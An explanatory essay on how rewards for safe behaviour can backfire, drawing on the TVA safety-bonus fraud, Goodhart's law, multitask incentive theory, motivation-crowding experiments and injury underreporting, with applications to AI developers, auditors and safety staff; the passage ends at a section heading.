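# How rewards for safe behavior can backfire and reduce safety

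## What a safety reward is and when it counts as backfiring

A safety reward is any benefit given for safe conduct or for a safety result. Governments subsidize safety research, employers pay bonuses for low accident counts, software companies pay outsiders who report flaws, and regulators go easier on firms they trust. Most of these rewards are meant well and some help, but others leave people in more danger than if nobody had offered them. Companies that build AI systems and the governments that oversee them now give and receive many of the same rewards.

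A safety bonus went wrong at three nuclear power sites of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government agency that supplies electricity. The TVA paid its contractor, the Shaw Group, bonuses for meeting performance goals, including worker safety. It judged safety by injury rates and the total number of injuries at each site, according to ISHN's *Contractor falsified safety health records in order to collect bonuses*. Shaw's safety manager, Walter Cardin, kept the numbers low by falsifying them. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013), described evidence of over 80 injuries that Cardin had not properly recorded, including broken bones and torn ligaments. Shaw collected more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses based on the false rates. Some workers testified that their medical treatment was denied or delayed because of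 the fraud. A judge sentenced Cardin to 78 months in prison, and Shaw paid back twice what it had gained.

### Working, wasted and backfiring rewards

A safety reward backfires when actual safety ends up lower than it would have been without the reward. This is different from safety being lower than it was last year. Accidents can rise after a company introduces a bonus because the company took on a harder job. They can also fall, but by less than they would have without the bonus.

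A reward works if it makes safety higher than it would have been otherwise, even if the payer overpaid. If safety is unchanged, the payer wasted the money. Waste matters, since the same money might have bought guardrails, but it is a different problem from a backfire, which lowers safety. Someone who finds that a reward is wasted should look for a cheaper or better one, but someone who finds that it backfires should stop giving it, even if it costs nothing.

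The Shaw case sits close to the line between the two. If Cardin had only altered entries in a ledger, the TVA would have lost $2.5 million, but its sites would have been as safe as before. The case looks like a backfire because workers' treatment was delayed. William Killian, the U.S. Attorney, said the fraud also made employees more reluctant to report injuries, left safety problems on the sites unaddressed, and had people working through medical conditions that put them and others at risk of more injuries. Killian was describing a case his office had prosecuted and won. Nobody ran the same sites without the bonus, and the bonus may have made some foremen more careful, which the trial had no reason to examine. The size of the net harm is therefore unknown, though the untreated workers were clearly harmed.

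The recorded injury rate looked good throughout, so it didn't help uncover any of this. The TVA's inspector general investigated for six years, with staff reviewing over 500,000 documents and interviewing hundreds of witnesses. To tell a working reward from a backfire, an evaluator usually needs a second source of information that the reward does not affect, which in this case was medical records and the injured workers. Getting that information can take a lot of time and work.

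### The kinds of reward, and who receives them in AI

A subsidy pays part or all of the cost of safety work. A prize goes to the best entry in a contest, and a bonus is extra pay for reaching a target. A bounty is a standing offer to pay whoever finds a flaw. A good rating improves its holder's reputation, which may bring in customers. An exemption spares its holder something unpleasant, such as an inspection or a lawsuit. AI researchers also use "reward" for the numerical signal that shapes a model during training, but safety rewards go to people and organizations.

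The most valuable reward on offer to AI developers is often an exemption. The European Union's AI Act sets obligations for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and those companies may sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code. Companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, because the Commission's AI Office will know less about what they are doing. This reason is sensible, but it means that a company can get lighter scrutiny by signing, before it has done what the code asks. The code came out on July 10, 2025, less than a month before the obligations began to apply, and the AI Office said that it would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their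 commitments if they had not yet carried all of them out.

California considered a larger exemption in a bill called SB 813. A March 2025 draft would have given developers civil immunity for harms from AI models certified by a designated private body, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill stalled that year. Fathom, one of its backers, then told Axios that a new version would change the type of legal protection companies got for taking part (*Bill spotlight*, 2025). CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in 2026, along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

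Outside researchers mostly receive subsidies and bounties. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It has about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists the maximum grant as £1 million. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks other than ordinary security flaws, such as text planted by an attacker that takes over a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI has since raised its top bug bounty payout to $172,000, for exceptional critical findings, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec,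 2026).

An auditor's reward is the fee and the prospect of being hired again. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors to assess their compliance with the state's new AI safety law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If a developer chooses its own auditor, an auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Staff inside AI companies can also earn bonuses and promotions for safety results, much as Shaw earned its payments from the TVA. Managers who reward safety results have to choose what to count, and much of the trouble with these rewards starts with that choice.

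### Paying for a proxy

Safety cannot be rewarded directly because it consists largely of things that do not happen, and nobody can count those. People who offer safety rewards therefore choose a proxy measure, which is something they can count and reward instead. The TVA based its payments on recorded injuries, and the European code offers lighter scrutiny to those who sign it.

The management scholar Steven Kerr wrote an essay on this mistake in 1975, and a management journal reprinted an updated version as a classic twenty years later. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) observes that most organisms find out which activities bring rewards and then do those things, "or at least pretend to do" them, often to the near exclusion of everything else. A person can lower safety by really doing more of A, which leaves less time for B, or by faking A, but better record-keeping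 will catch only the faking.

A related idea in economics is Goodhart's law, Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), several central banks adopted monetary statistics as targets in the 1970s, and in most cases the relationship between the chosen statistic and inflation then broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

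Taken literally, that would condemn every reward based on a number, which is too strong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when the law applies. They write the measure M as the true goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

Selecting the highest scores on M selects partly for high G and partly for a large error ξ. How bad this is depends on how often very large errors occur. If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that the link between measure and goal weakens only slowly as selection gets stricter. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extremely large ones occasionally occur, the highest scores can come mostly from error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal.

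They also give a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when large errors are common. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more narrowly than about the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. A prize for the best of a hundred entries selects the top 1%, and it is hard to believe that any existing test of AI safety tracks real safety that closely.

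El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assumed that the size of the error is unrelated to the true goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. In one of their examples, large errors occur with low values of the goal, so maximizing the measure drives the goal toward its minimum. This could well apply to safety, since the firms with the most to hide gain the most from a measure that overstates their safety. Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe a "benign" case, in which the measure stops being informative at its highest values but the goal keeps rising.

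The strong law and backfiring are closely related but not the same. The strong law describes what happens as pressure on the measure keeps growing, whereas a reward backfires when it leaves safety worse than it would be with no reward. An employer can raise a bonus well past the point where it does the most good and still have a safer plant than it would with no bonus.

### When strong pay is worse than none

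Goodhart's law concerns measures and leaves out how the person who receives the reward spends their time. The standard reference on that is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). It models a principal, who pays, and an agent, who decides how to divide effort among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but curiosity and creative thinking badly, so a teacher whose pay depends on scores has a reason to spend more time on basic skills and less on the other two. Some teachers even cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to get a better performance rating.

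Write task 1 for the measured task and task 2 for the unmeasured one. In the model, the best bonus for task 1 rises and falls with this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more of each task. C₁₂ is how much the agent's cost of doing more of one task rises with extra work on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of task 2 rises as the agent does more of it. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the second term lowers the bonus. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the whole expression becomes negative, and the principal does best by discouraging a task that is useful in itself. When doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the case for a bonus is stronger.

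When tasks compete for a worker's effort and one of them cannot be measured, strong incentive pay for the measured task can be worse than no incentive pay at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme case of this for a contractor remodeling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not attention to detail, and a job with no attention to detail is worth nothing. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and does not mind how those hours are divided, so on a fixed wage the contractor will divide them as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor will spend every hour on punctuality, because only those hours earn extra money. The fixed wage is better even if the contractor is indifferent to financial risk and the homeowner can measure punctuality perfectly, so a more accurate measure of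 punctuality would not make the bonus worthwhile.

Real agents seldom swing all the way like this. An invented example with gentler assumptions gives a better feel for the sizes involved. Suppose a safety team at an AI company has 10 hours to divide between running measured tests (a hours) and searching in an open-ended way for hazards that nobody has thought of yet (b hours). Let the safety that results be

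2√a + 4√b

The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task adds less than the hour before it. A team that cares only about safety divides its time so that the last hour on each task adds the same amount of safety. That gives a = 2, b = 8 and a safety of 14.1.

Now the company adds a bonus for test results, worth 6√a to the team. The team still cares about safety as much as before, but it now maximizes 8√a + 4√b, which is highest when a = 8 and b = 2. The measured score, √a, doubles, but safety falls 20%, to 11.3.

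| Bonus | Hours on tests (a) | Hours on open search (b) | Measured score (√a) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 1.4 | 14.1 |
| 2√a | 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 13.4 |
| 6√a | 8 | 2 | 2.8 | 11.3 |

A manager who sees only the fourth column will think the bonus is a success and may well raise it. The loss comes entirely from the hours the team no longer spends on the open search. Nobody in the example cheats or stops caring, and the tests are worth running. The loss would be larger if the payment also weakened the team's own wish to be careful, an effect that psychologists and economists call crowding out.

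The result in this example depends heavily on where the team started. The team was already giving all 10 hours to safety and dividing them perfectly, so a bonus could only make things worse. Suppose instead that without the bonus the team would have given safety only 4 hours and spent the other 6 making the product faster. Divided in the best way, those 4 hours produce safety of 8.9. If the bonus draws in all 10 hours, safety rises to 11.3 even though the hours are badly divided. The bonus reduces safety only if the team would otherwise have given it more than 6.4 optimally divided hours. The same bonus therefore helps a team that was neglecting safety and harms one that was already taking it seriously, and a payer who does not know how the team would have behaved without the bonus cannot predict the result from its design alone.

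A safety reward can fail by diverting effort. It can also lead people to hide accidents, create or rename hazards to claim a subsidy, overwhelm reviewers with worthless reports, make a rating look better than it should, or lose their own motive to be careful. AI companies can also earn credit for safety they have not delivered, which is known as safety-washing, and they respond to any reward while competing with one another.

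## When payment weakens the motive to be careful

The bonus for test results lowered safety from 14.1 to 11.3 even though the invented safety team cared about safety as much as before. If the bonus had also halved the team's own concern for safety, the team would have spent 9.2 of its 10 hours on tests, and safety would have fallen to 9.6.

People also tend to do more of what they are paid to do, so crowding out makes a payment backfire only if the lost motive reduces care more than the money increases it. Many experiments measure only the motive, so they can show crowding out even where the payment would have done more good than harm. Rewards can also strengthen a motive, which is known as crowding in.

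### How payment can weaken a motive

People who help for free consider whether someone needs the help, but payment can lead them to consider whether the money is worth the trouble. *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) suggests that mentioning money is enough to cause this change, and a small payment then looks like a bad deal. For example, an engineer may report faults because a fault might hurt someone. If the company starts paying $20 a report, the engineer may begin to wonder whether $20 is worth an hour of paperwork.

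Payment can also discourage people by what it implies. A worker who hears of a large bonus for a task may conclude that the task is unpleasant, or that the employer doesn't trust anyone to do it properly without a bonus. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a model of this effect in 2003. They later wrote that it suits child rearing, education and the management of employees, where the person offering the reward may know something that the other does not, but that it fits voting and giving blood poorly. In *Motivation Crowding Theory*, a survey of the research, Frey and Jegen (2000) expect a reward to weaken people's own motivation (crowding out) when they feel that it controls them, and to strengthen it (crowding in) when they feel that it supports them.

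For acts of that kind Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, offer another explanation, which is that payment makes a good deed look greedy. Someone who gives blood for nothing shows concern for other people. Someone who gives blood for $50 may be just as concerned or may want the $50, and nobody watching can tell which. In the model, a person keeps contributing until the cost of contributing a little more equals the sum of three motives:

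C′(a) = v_a + v_y × y + r(a, y)

Here a is the amount the person contributes, and C′(a) is the cost of contributing slightly more. The person values the good cause at v_a and money at v_y, and y is the rate of pay. The last term, r, is the effect of a slightly larger contribution on the person's reputation. Higher pay raises the second term, but it can shrink r, because observers attribute more of the contribution to money. If r shrinks by more than the second term grows, the person contributes less.

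Bénabou and Tirole solve a version of this in which people differ in public spirit and in their desire for money, each following its own bell curve. If people want to look public-spirited but don't mind looking greedy, the average contribution, in suitable units, is

v_a + v_y × y + m / (1 + s²y²)

where v_a and v_y are now averages, m is how much people care about looking public-spirited, and s is how widely they differ in their desire for money relative to how widely they differ in public spirit. One of the paper's illustrations uses v_a = 4, v_y = 3 and s = 0.2. With those values the formula gives the following contributions:

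| Rate of pay (y) | People who don't care about their image (m = 0) | People who care about it a lot (m = 44) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 48 |
| 1 | 7 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 19 | 41 |
| 10 | 34 | 42.8 |
| 15 | 49 | 53.4 |

People who don't care about their image give more with every increase in pay. People who do care about it give far more than the first group when unpaid, but they give less at any rate of pay between about 2 and 12.7 than they would for nothing. A very small payment doesn't reduce giving in this version of the model. It can if people also dislike looking greedy, especially when there is much more doubt about how badly they want money than about how much they care for the cause.

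The model also covers good deeds that nobody sees. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their own character partly by their past actions. Someone who took money for a good deed may later doubt that the deed was good.

An experiment described by Bénabou and Tirole fits this account. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people whether they would join a blood donor program. Of the women, 52% were willing without pay, 30% for about $7, and 53% if they could give the payment to charity. Pay made no significant difference among the men. The charity result suggests that these women objected more to keeping the money than to being offered it. Bénabou and Tirole explain the difference between the sexes by assuming that women care more about appearing compassionate, which the experiment did not measure.

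If image is the reason, pay should work less well when other people are watching. One group of researchers tested this with 161 undergraduates at Princeton University, who could earn donations for a charity by repeatedly pressing two keys for up to five minutes. For charities that the students thought others approved of, those working in private pressed 548 pairs of keys on average without pay and 740 with it. Those who had to tell the room what they had done pressed 822 pairs without pay and 702 with it. Pay therefore increased effort only in private, which is crowding out, but the experiment did not show a backfire because the drop in public was small enough to be chance.

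### Blood donors and a nuclear waste site

*The Gift Relationship*, a 1970 book by the social scientist Richard Titmuss, popularized the idea that payment drives out generosity. Titmuss compared the American system of paying for blood with the British system of unpaid donation. He argued that pay attracted poorer donors, who were more likely to carry diseases such as hepatitis, and put off people who gave out of altruism. Frey and Jegen believe this crowding out is real and important, but concede that Titmuss had no serious evidence for it.

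Most field trials since then have contradicted Titmuss. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review from about 2016, describes studies in several countries in which T-shirts, gift cards and time off work brought in more blood without attracting a larger share of unsuitable donors. Donors also gave no less after a reward ended than they had before it began. But at American Red Cross blood drives in northern Ohio, part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have gone to a neighboring drive that offered nothing, so the overall gain was smaller than it looked.

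Most of these rewards were gifts, which donors may have taken as thanks. The Red Cross also gave its gifts to everyone who came to donate, including people whose blood it could not use, so nobody had to lie about their health to get one. Cash may work differently. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1973 study by William Upton in which money brought in new donors but reduced donations by people who had regularly given for free. If that is right, whether paying for blood backfires depends on how many regular unpaid donors a blood bank already has.

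Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a much larger effect in spring 1993, when they surveyed residents of a Swiss region that might have to host a nuclear waste repository. At first, 50.8% of respondents agreed to have it in their community. When they were asked again and told that parliament had decided to compensate everyone who lived there, agreement fell to 24.6%, as Frey and Jegen report. The offers were 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 Swiss francs per person per year, large sums for people whose median household income was 5,250 francs a month. The size of the offer made no significant difference.

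Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger (1996), in *The old lady visits your backyard*, attribute the fall in support to a loss of public spirit and to people refusing what they saw as a bribe. They still think compensation can eventually win a community over, through what they call a "compensation cycle".

Nobody in the survey was about to receive either the money or the waste, so it was easy to turn down the payment. IZA World of Labor raises this objection to the negative findings in general. It argues that people in surveys give the answer they think respectable, and that studies of actual behavior mostly find that rewards work.

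That warning is fair for the waste site, but some of the negative findings concern actual behavior. Frey and Jegen describe a Swiss study by Frey and Lorenz Goette, in which volunteers who received any payment worked about four hours less than they would have without it. Larger payments brought back some of that work, but volunteers who received the median payment still worked less than they would have unpaid. The study was not an experiment, so it relied on statistical corrections to separate the effect of pay from other differences between volunteers.

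### Small payments to charity collectors

Gneezy and Rustichini ran an experiment with Israeli high school students who went door to door in pairs collecting for charity. They told all the students that the cause was important and that everyone would learn how much each pair had collected. They promised 30 pairs 1% of what they collected, promised another 30 pairs 10%, and offered the remaining 30 pairs no payment.

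| Pay | Average collected (shekels) | Pairs that collected nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 238.67 | 3 |
| 1% | 153.67 | 9 |
| 10% | 219.33 | 2 |

The pairs paid 1% collected 36% less than the unpaid pairs. The pairs paid 10% collected about as much as the unpaid pairs, so the larger payment was wasted.

The statistical support for the drop is weak. If the 1% payment made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Most of the gap came from pairs who hardly tried, and among pairs who collected at least 100 shekels, those on 1% and those unpaid did not differ significantly. The ten best pairs on 1% still collected clearly less than the ten best unpaid pairs, 316 shekels against 439. But each rate of pay covered only two groups of 15 pairs, and one unenthusiastic group could have lowered the average a lot.

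In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior*, Asulin and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 245 pairs of students. Pairs paid 1% of what they collected again raised less than unpaid pairs, even though the researchers had made it clear that they, not the charity, were paying. Pairs raised the most when the researchers offered no money but stressed the importance of the task and gave public recognition.

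Gneezy and Rustichini saw the same pattern in a task with no charity involved. They gave 160 university students a 50-question test and paid them all a fixed fee for turning up. Students who got nothing extra answered 28.4 questions correctly on average. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer averaged 23.1, and those who earned one or three shekels averaged about 34. The drop at the lowest rate was again only weakly significant. If it is real, image can hardly be the whole explanation, because nobody looks greedy or generous for doing well on a test. The drop fits better with the idea that the students had begun to see the test as a poor trade.

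Most people asked to decide on the pay did not expect a small payment to lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini gave each of 53 other students a share in one test-taker's results and the option of using part of it to pay that person a tenth of a shekel per answer. Forty-six chose to pay, as did most of those given a similar choice about the charity collectors. A manager who offers a token bonus for hazard reports could easily make the same mistake.

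It is hard to know in advance which payments people will consider small. Gneezy and Rustichini think people compare a payment with everything else at stake, so a substantial sum can still seem insulting when health or reputation is involved. This might be why 7,500 francs a year worked no better than 2,500 at the Swiss waste site.

### A fine that parents treated as a price

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), the most famous study in this field, tested a fine rather than a reward. It covered ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay with the children when parents arrived late. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers had six of the centers charge 10 shekels, a little under $3, whenever a parent came more than ten minutes late. The other four centers changed nothing.

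Late arrivals at the six centers rose from an average of 8 per center each week to about 16 while the fine was in force. When the centers dropped the fine after 12 weeks, late arrivals did not fall back, and they averaged nearly 19 in the last four weeks. At the other four centers, they stayed at or below their starting level of 10.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they cannot tell from their data which is right. Parents may have felt guilty about taking advantage of a patient teacher, then stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for the extra time, which would be crowding out. Alternatively, parents may have been selfish throughout. Before the fine, they didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and the center might conceivably have expelled their child. They learned from the fine that the worst outcome was paying 10 shekels, and they remembered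 this after the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) replicated their finding in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, which used ten centers, six of them with a fine, and recorded each family separately. Lateness rose after the fine began and rose further after it ended. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. This doesn't quite fit the guilt explanation, since those families presumably felt the least guilt to begin with.

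Other researchers later described the day-care situation to people in an online survey and got the opposite result. Respondents said that a fine would make them come late less often, and that they would go back to their old habits once it ended. The survey found very little sign that fines weakened social motives. This does not overturn the two field studies, because parents may not know how a fine would affect them. But it does not fit the view that surveys exaggerate crowding out. Although people asked about payment for the waste site showed a large backfire, the day-care survey did not find the one that had appeared twice in real behavior.

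The day-care studies are indirect evidence about safety rewards. They show that putting a price on something can lastingly change what people think they are allowed to do, but not that paying parents to arrive on time would have made more of them late.

### After the payment stops

Few safety rewards last forever, and one that worked while it lasted could still lower safety after it ends. Psychologists have studied this possibility more than any other part of the subject. Their usual design goes back to a 1971 experiment by Edward Deci, in which college students played with a puzzle in three sessions. Deci paid some of them for solving it in the second session. In the third, when he paid nobody, those students spent less time on the puzzle than the students he had never paid.

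*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of this general kind. It reports the effect of rewards on how much people chose to do the task once they were free to stop, measured in standard deviations (d).

| What people received | Effect on later free choice (d) |
|---|---|
| A reward for doing the task at all | −0.40 |
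| A reward for finishing it | −0.36 |
| A reward for doing it well | −0.28 |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 |

An effect of d = −0.40 means that the average rewarded person does less of the task afterward than about 66% of unrewarded people. Rewards had a smaller effect on how interesting people said the task was, between −0.15 and −0.17 for the two kinds of reward at the top of the table.

These figures are open to dispute. Cameron and Pierce combined much of the same research in 1994, and their work led many readers to conclude that crowding out was "largely a myth". Frey and Jegen side with Deci's team, who replied that the earlier analysis left out nearly 20% of the relevant studies as outliers, misclassified others, and included boring tasks, for which people had no enjoyment to lose. That last point also limits how far the figures apply to safety. Checking valves and filling in incident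 forms are seldom fun, and people do them well mainly out of a sense of duty, which experiments with enjoyable puzzles don't measure.

Studies of more serious behavior have mostly found no harm after payment ends. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments in which 2,894 people who use natural resources made 44,540 decisions about conserving them. Payments increased conservation, and on average people did not conserve less after the payments stopped than they would have without them. Vorlaufer and colleagues question how well the experiments were designed and how far they apply to real conservation programs. In a field experiment described by IZA World of Labor, teachers at informal schools in rural India were monitored and received extra pay for attendance. They were absent less often both during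 the program and after it.

Studies disagree about whether paying people to get vaccinated has harmful side effects. Schneider and colleagues (2023) reported none in a *Nature* article, *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*. Huynh and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation*, based on a priming experiment, in which researchers bring something to people's minds and then look for a change in their responses. Both conclusions could be true if payment weakens people's motives without reducing how many of them get vaccinated.

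The most careful recent evidence of harm comes from rural Senegal, where Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025) gave 2,058 people real money and let them donate some of it toward a public good (*Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*). Each person made this choice twice, once with a private reward for donating and once without. The reward grew with the donation only up to a fixed threshold. People already donating more than the threshold could earn nothing extra by donating more, and could donate slightly less without losing any of the reward. The researchers reasoned that if such people cut their donations, the likely cause was that giving had become less satisfying.

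Those people gave 13% less when the reward was on offer. The drop was largest among the most generous donors and among wealthier and better-educated people. Some drop would appear by chance, since people who gave unusually much in one game will tend to give less in another. Lancker and colleagues argue that chance would cause the same drop whichever game came first, but the drop was mainly in people who played without the reward first. Among people who played with the reward first, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the reward.

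People may also have taken the threshold as a sign of how much was enough. A reward for meeting a safety standard could have the same effect, and firms or workers who had been exceeding the standard could slip back toward it. Whether overall safety fell would depend on how many of those below the standard improved.

### The average effect of pay

A collection of striking experiments can mislead if journals prefer striking results. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) gathers 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and corrects them for this preference. The correction works because small, imprecise studies need large effects to reach significance. If these studies report systematically larger effects than precise ones, journals and researchers have probably been leaving out statistically insignificant results.

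The economists' bias favored studies in which pay worked. After correction for this bias, pay had almost no effect on performance in field experiments, whatever the task or the size of the reward. Laboratory experiments still showed a small benefit, a correlation of 0.07 between pay and performance. Pay was slightly less effective for charitable and other public-spirited behavior than for games and work.

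This counts against the usual economic view that people do more when they earn more, but it doesn't support the opposite view either. An average effect near zero means that most such payments were wasted rather than harmful. It could also hide payments that helped in some cases and did harm in others. In Gneezy and Rustichini's 50-question test, for example, people scored lower when paid a tenth of a shekel per answer than when paid nothing extra, but higher when paid one shekel. The earlier meta-analyses in psychology, including the one by Deci and colleagues, didn't correct for publication bias, so the true effects there may be smaller than the table suggests. Many of the underlying experiments were also small. Cala and colleagues cite a survey of 82 papers in which the median experimental group had 15 people.

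### Rewards for whistleblowers

Whistleblowing is more like safety work than clicking keys for charity is. A whistleblower reports something dangerous or illegal out of conscience and often suffers greatly for it, and some governments pay for such reports. *The Incentives Matrix*, a 2010 paper by the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, used survey experiments with more than 2,000 employees to compare rewards with legal duties, fines and protection from retaliation. It found that offering money would reduce reporting in some cases. A reward was unnecessary and could do harm when the misconduct already provoked strong moral feelings, but people needed a large reward to report misconduct that did not. As with the waste site, these findings rest on what people said they would do.

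The main American programs offer large sums. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government can receive a share of what it recovers. In a 2010 study of large US corporate frauds, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed a much larger share of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and such rewards are often available, than in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the comparison gives no sign that the prospect of money kept employees quiet overall.

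These results are consistent with the charity experiment, in which paying 1% did harm and paying 10% did not. An award of several million dollars can make up for a lost career, and few people would turn it down to protect their image. A $100 gift card for reporting a colleague's shortcut is too small to make up for the trouble that may follow, yet large enough for colleagues to say that the person did it for the money. The big awards depend on a government collecting a penalty, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law gets nothing.

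### Firms and AI safety staff

Crowding out is most likely when the pay is small and visible and people already do the act out of conscience. People who were doing more than the reward requires have the most motive to lose. A reward is less risky where people were making little effort before, which is also why the test bonus helped the hypothetical team when it had been neglecting safety.

Unlike volunteers, employees already work for money, so a bonus doesn't turn their work into a trade. This may be why a survey of workplace incentives by the economist Canice Prendergast, quoted by Frey and Jegen, found little conclusive evidence of crowding out at work. But employees do care whether their employer trusts them. In a study of 116 managers at Dutch firms by Harry Barkema, described by Frey and Jegen, managers worked longer hours under closer supervision from a distant parent company, but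 shorter hours under closer supervision from their own chief executive. The study looked at supervision rather than pay and found only a correlation, but it suggests that the same measure can feel routine from one source and like an accusation from another.

Paying AI safety researchers to report hazards may weaken their motive to do so. Some presumably chose the work because they think it matters, and a bonus for each report could suggest that management expected them to stay silent without it. They are also paid enough that a modest bonus would do little to offset that insult. This is an inference from studies of students, volunteers and Dutch managers, and a field experiment inside an AI company could well produce different results.

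A company has no conscience for a payment to weaken, though its executives do. Frey and Jegen did not expect much crowding out among firms in competitive markets. Executives may also feel freer to cut corners after receiving credit for something good, which psychologists call moral licensing. For firms, though, the day-care study's other explanation is probably more important, because it applies equally to people who feel no guilt. The parents may have come later because they learned from the fine how little the center would do about lateness. A developer offered lighter scrutiny for signing a code learns something similar about its regulator, and will still know it if the offer is withdrawn.

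## Rewards for a clean record that encourage hiding accidents

A bonus for a clean record can do harm without weakening anyone's motive to be careful. Workers can earn it by having fewer accidents or by reporting fewer of the ones they have, and underreporting is often easier. At the TVA's nuclear sites, a manager hid accidents for the whole workforce, but more often the injured worker decides whether to report.

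The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, distinguishes two kinds of workplace safety incentive program. A rate-based program rewards low numbers of reported injuries or illnesses. In an example from GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), each worker gets $100 for a year with no reported injury. A behavior-based program rewards workers for actions such as pointing out a hazard or suggesting an improvement, perhaps with a gift card, and they can't earn that reward by keeping quiet.

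### When silence pays

Suppose a warehouse pays that $100, and in November a worker twists an ankle. Reporting it would get the worker treatment, perhaps a paid day off, and some protection if the ankle gets worse. If that is worth $60 to the worker, hiding the injury leaves them $40 better off. A worker with a broken leg has far more to gain from reporting it, and could hardly hide the injury anyway. The bonus therefore mostly removes minor injuries from the record.

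Suppose the warehouse instead pays $100 to each member of a 20-person team, but only if nobody on the team reports an injury. A worker with an injury worth $300 to report would have reported it under the individual bonus and come out $200 ahead. The worker still gains $200 by reporting under the team bonus, but the report costs the other 19 people $1,900 in total. If each of them paid the worker $11 to say nothing, the worker would receive $209, more than the gain from reporting, and they would still keep most of their bonuses. In practice they are more likely to use disapproval, which costs them less than paying the worker but leaves the worker worse off.

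The pressure to hide an injury also grows as the bonus date approaches. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone else's report will cost the team its bonus, then at the end of January the team has only a 57% chance of getting the money even if the injured worker stays silent. In the last days of December, the team is almost certain to get it if the worker stays silent. Once somebody reports an injury, the team loses the bonus, and for the rest of the year nobody has a bonus-related reason to hide injuries or avoid them.

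A bonus that leads people to hide injuries may still prevent more injuries than it causes. Imagine a factory that would have 120 injuries a year if nobody ever repaired anything. Each reported injury leads to a repair that prevents, on average, a quarter of another injury. Workers report 80% of injuries, so the factory has 100 a year. The owner then adds a bonus for low injury counts, and extra care cuts the starting figure of 120 by 10%. The result depends on how much reporting falls:

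| | Share of injuries reported | Injuries on record | Actual injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 80% | 80 | 100 |
| Bonus, reporting halves | 40% | 39 | 98 |
| Bonus, reporting falls by three-quarters | 20% | 21 | 103 |

The bonus slightly reduces injuries in the second row and increases them in the third. The record improves in both rows, but most in the third, where the most people get hurt.

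### What the studies of reporting found

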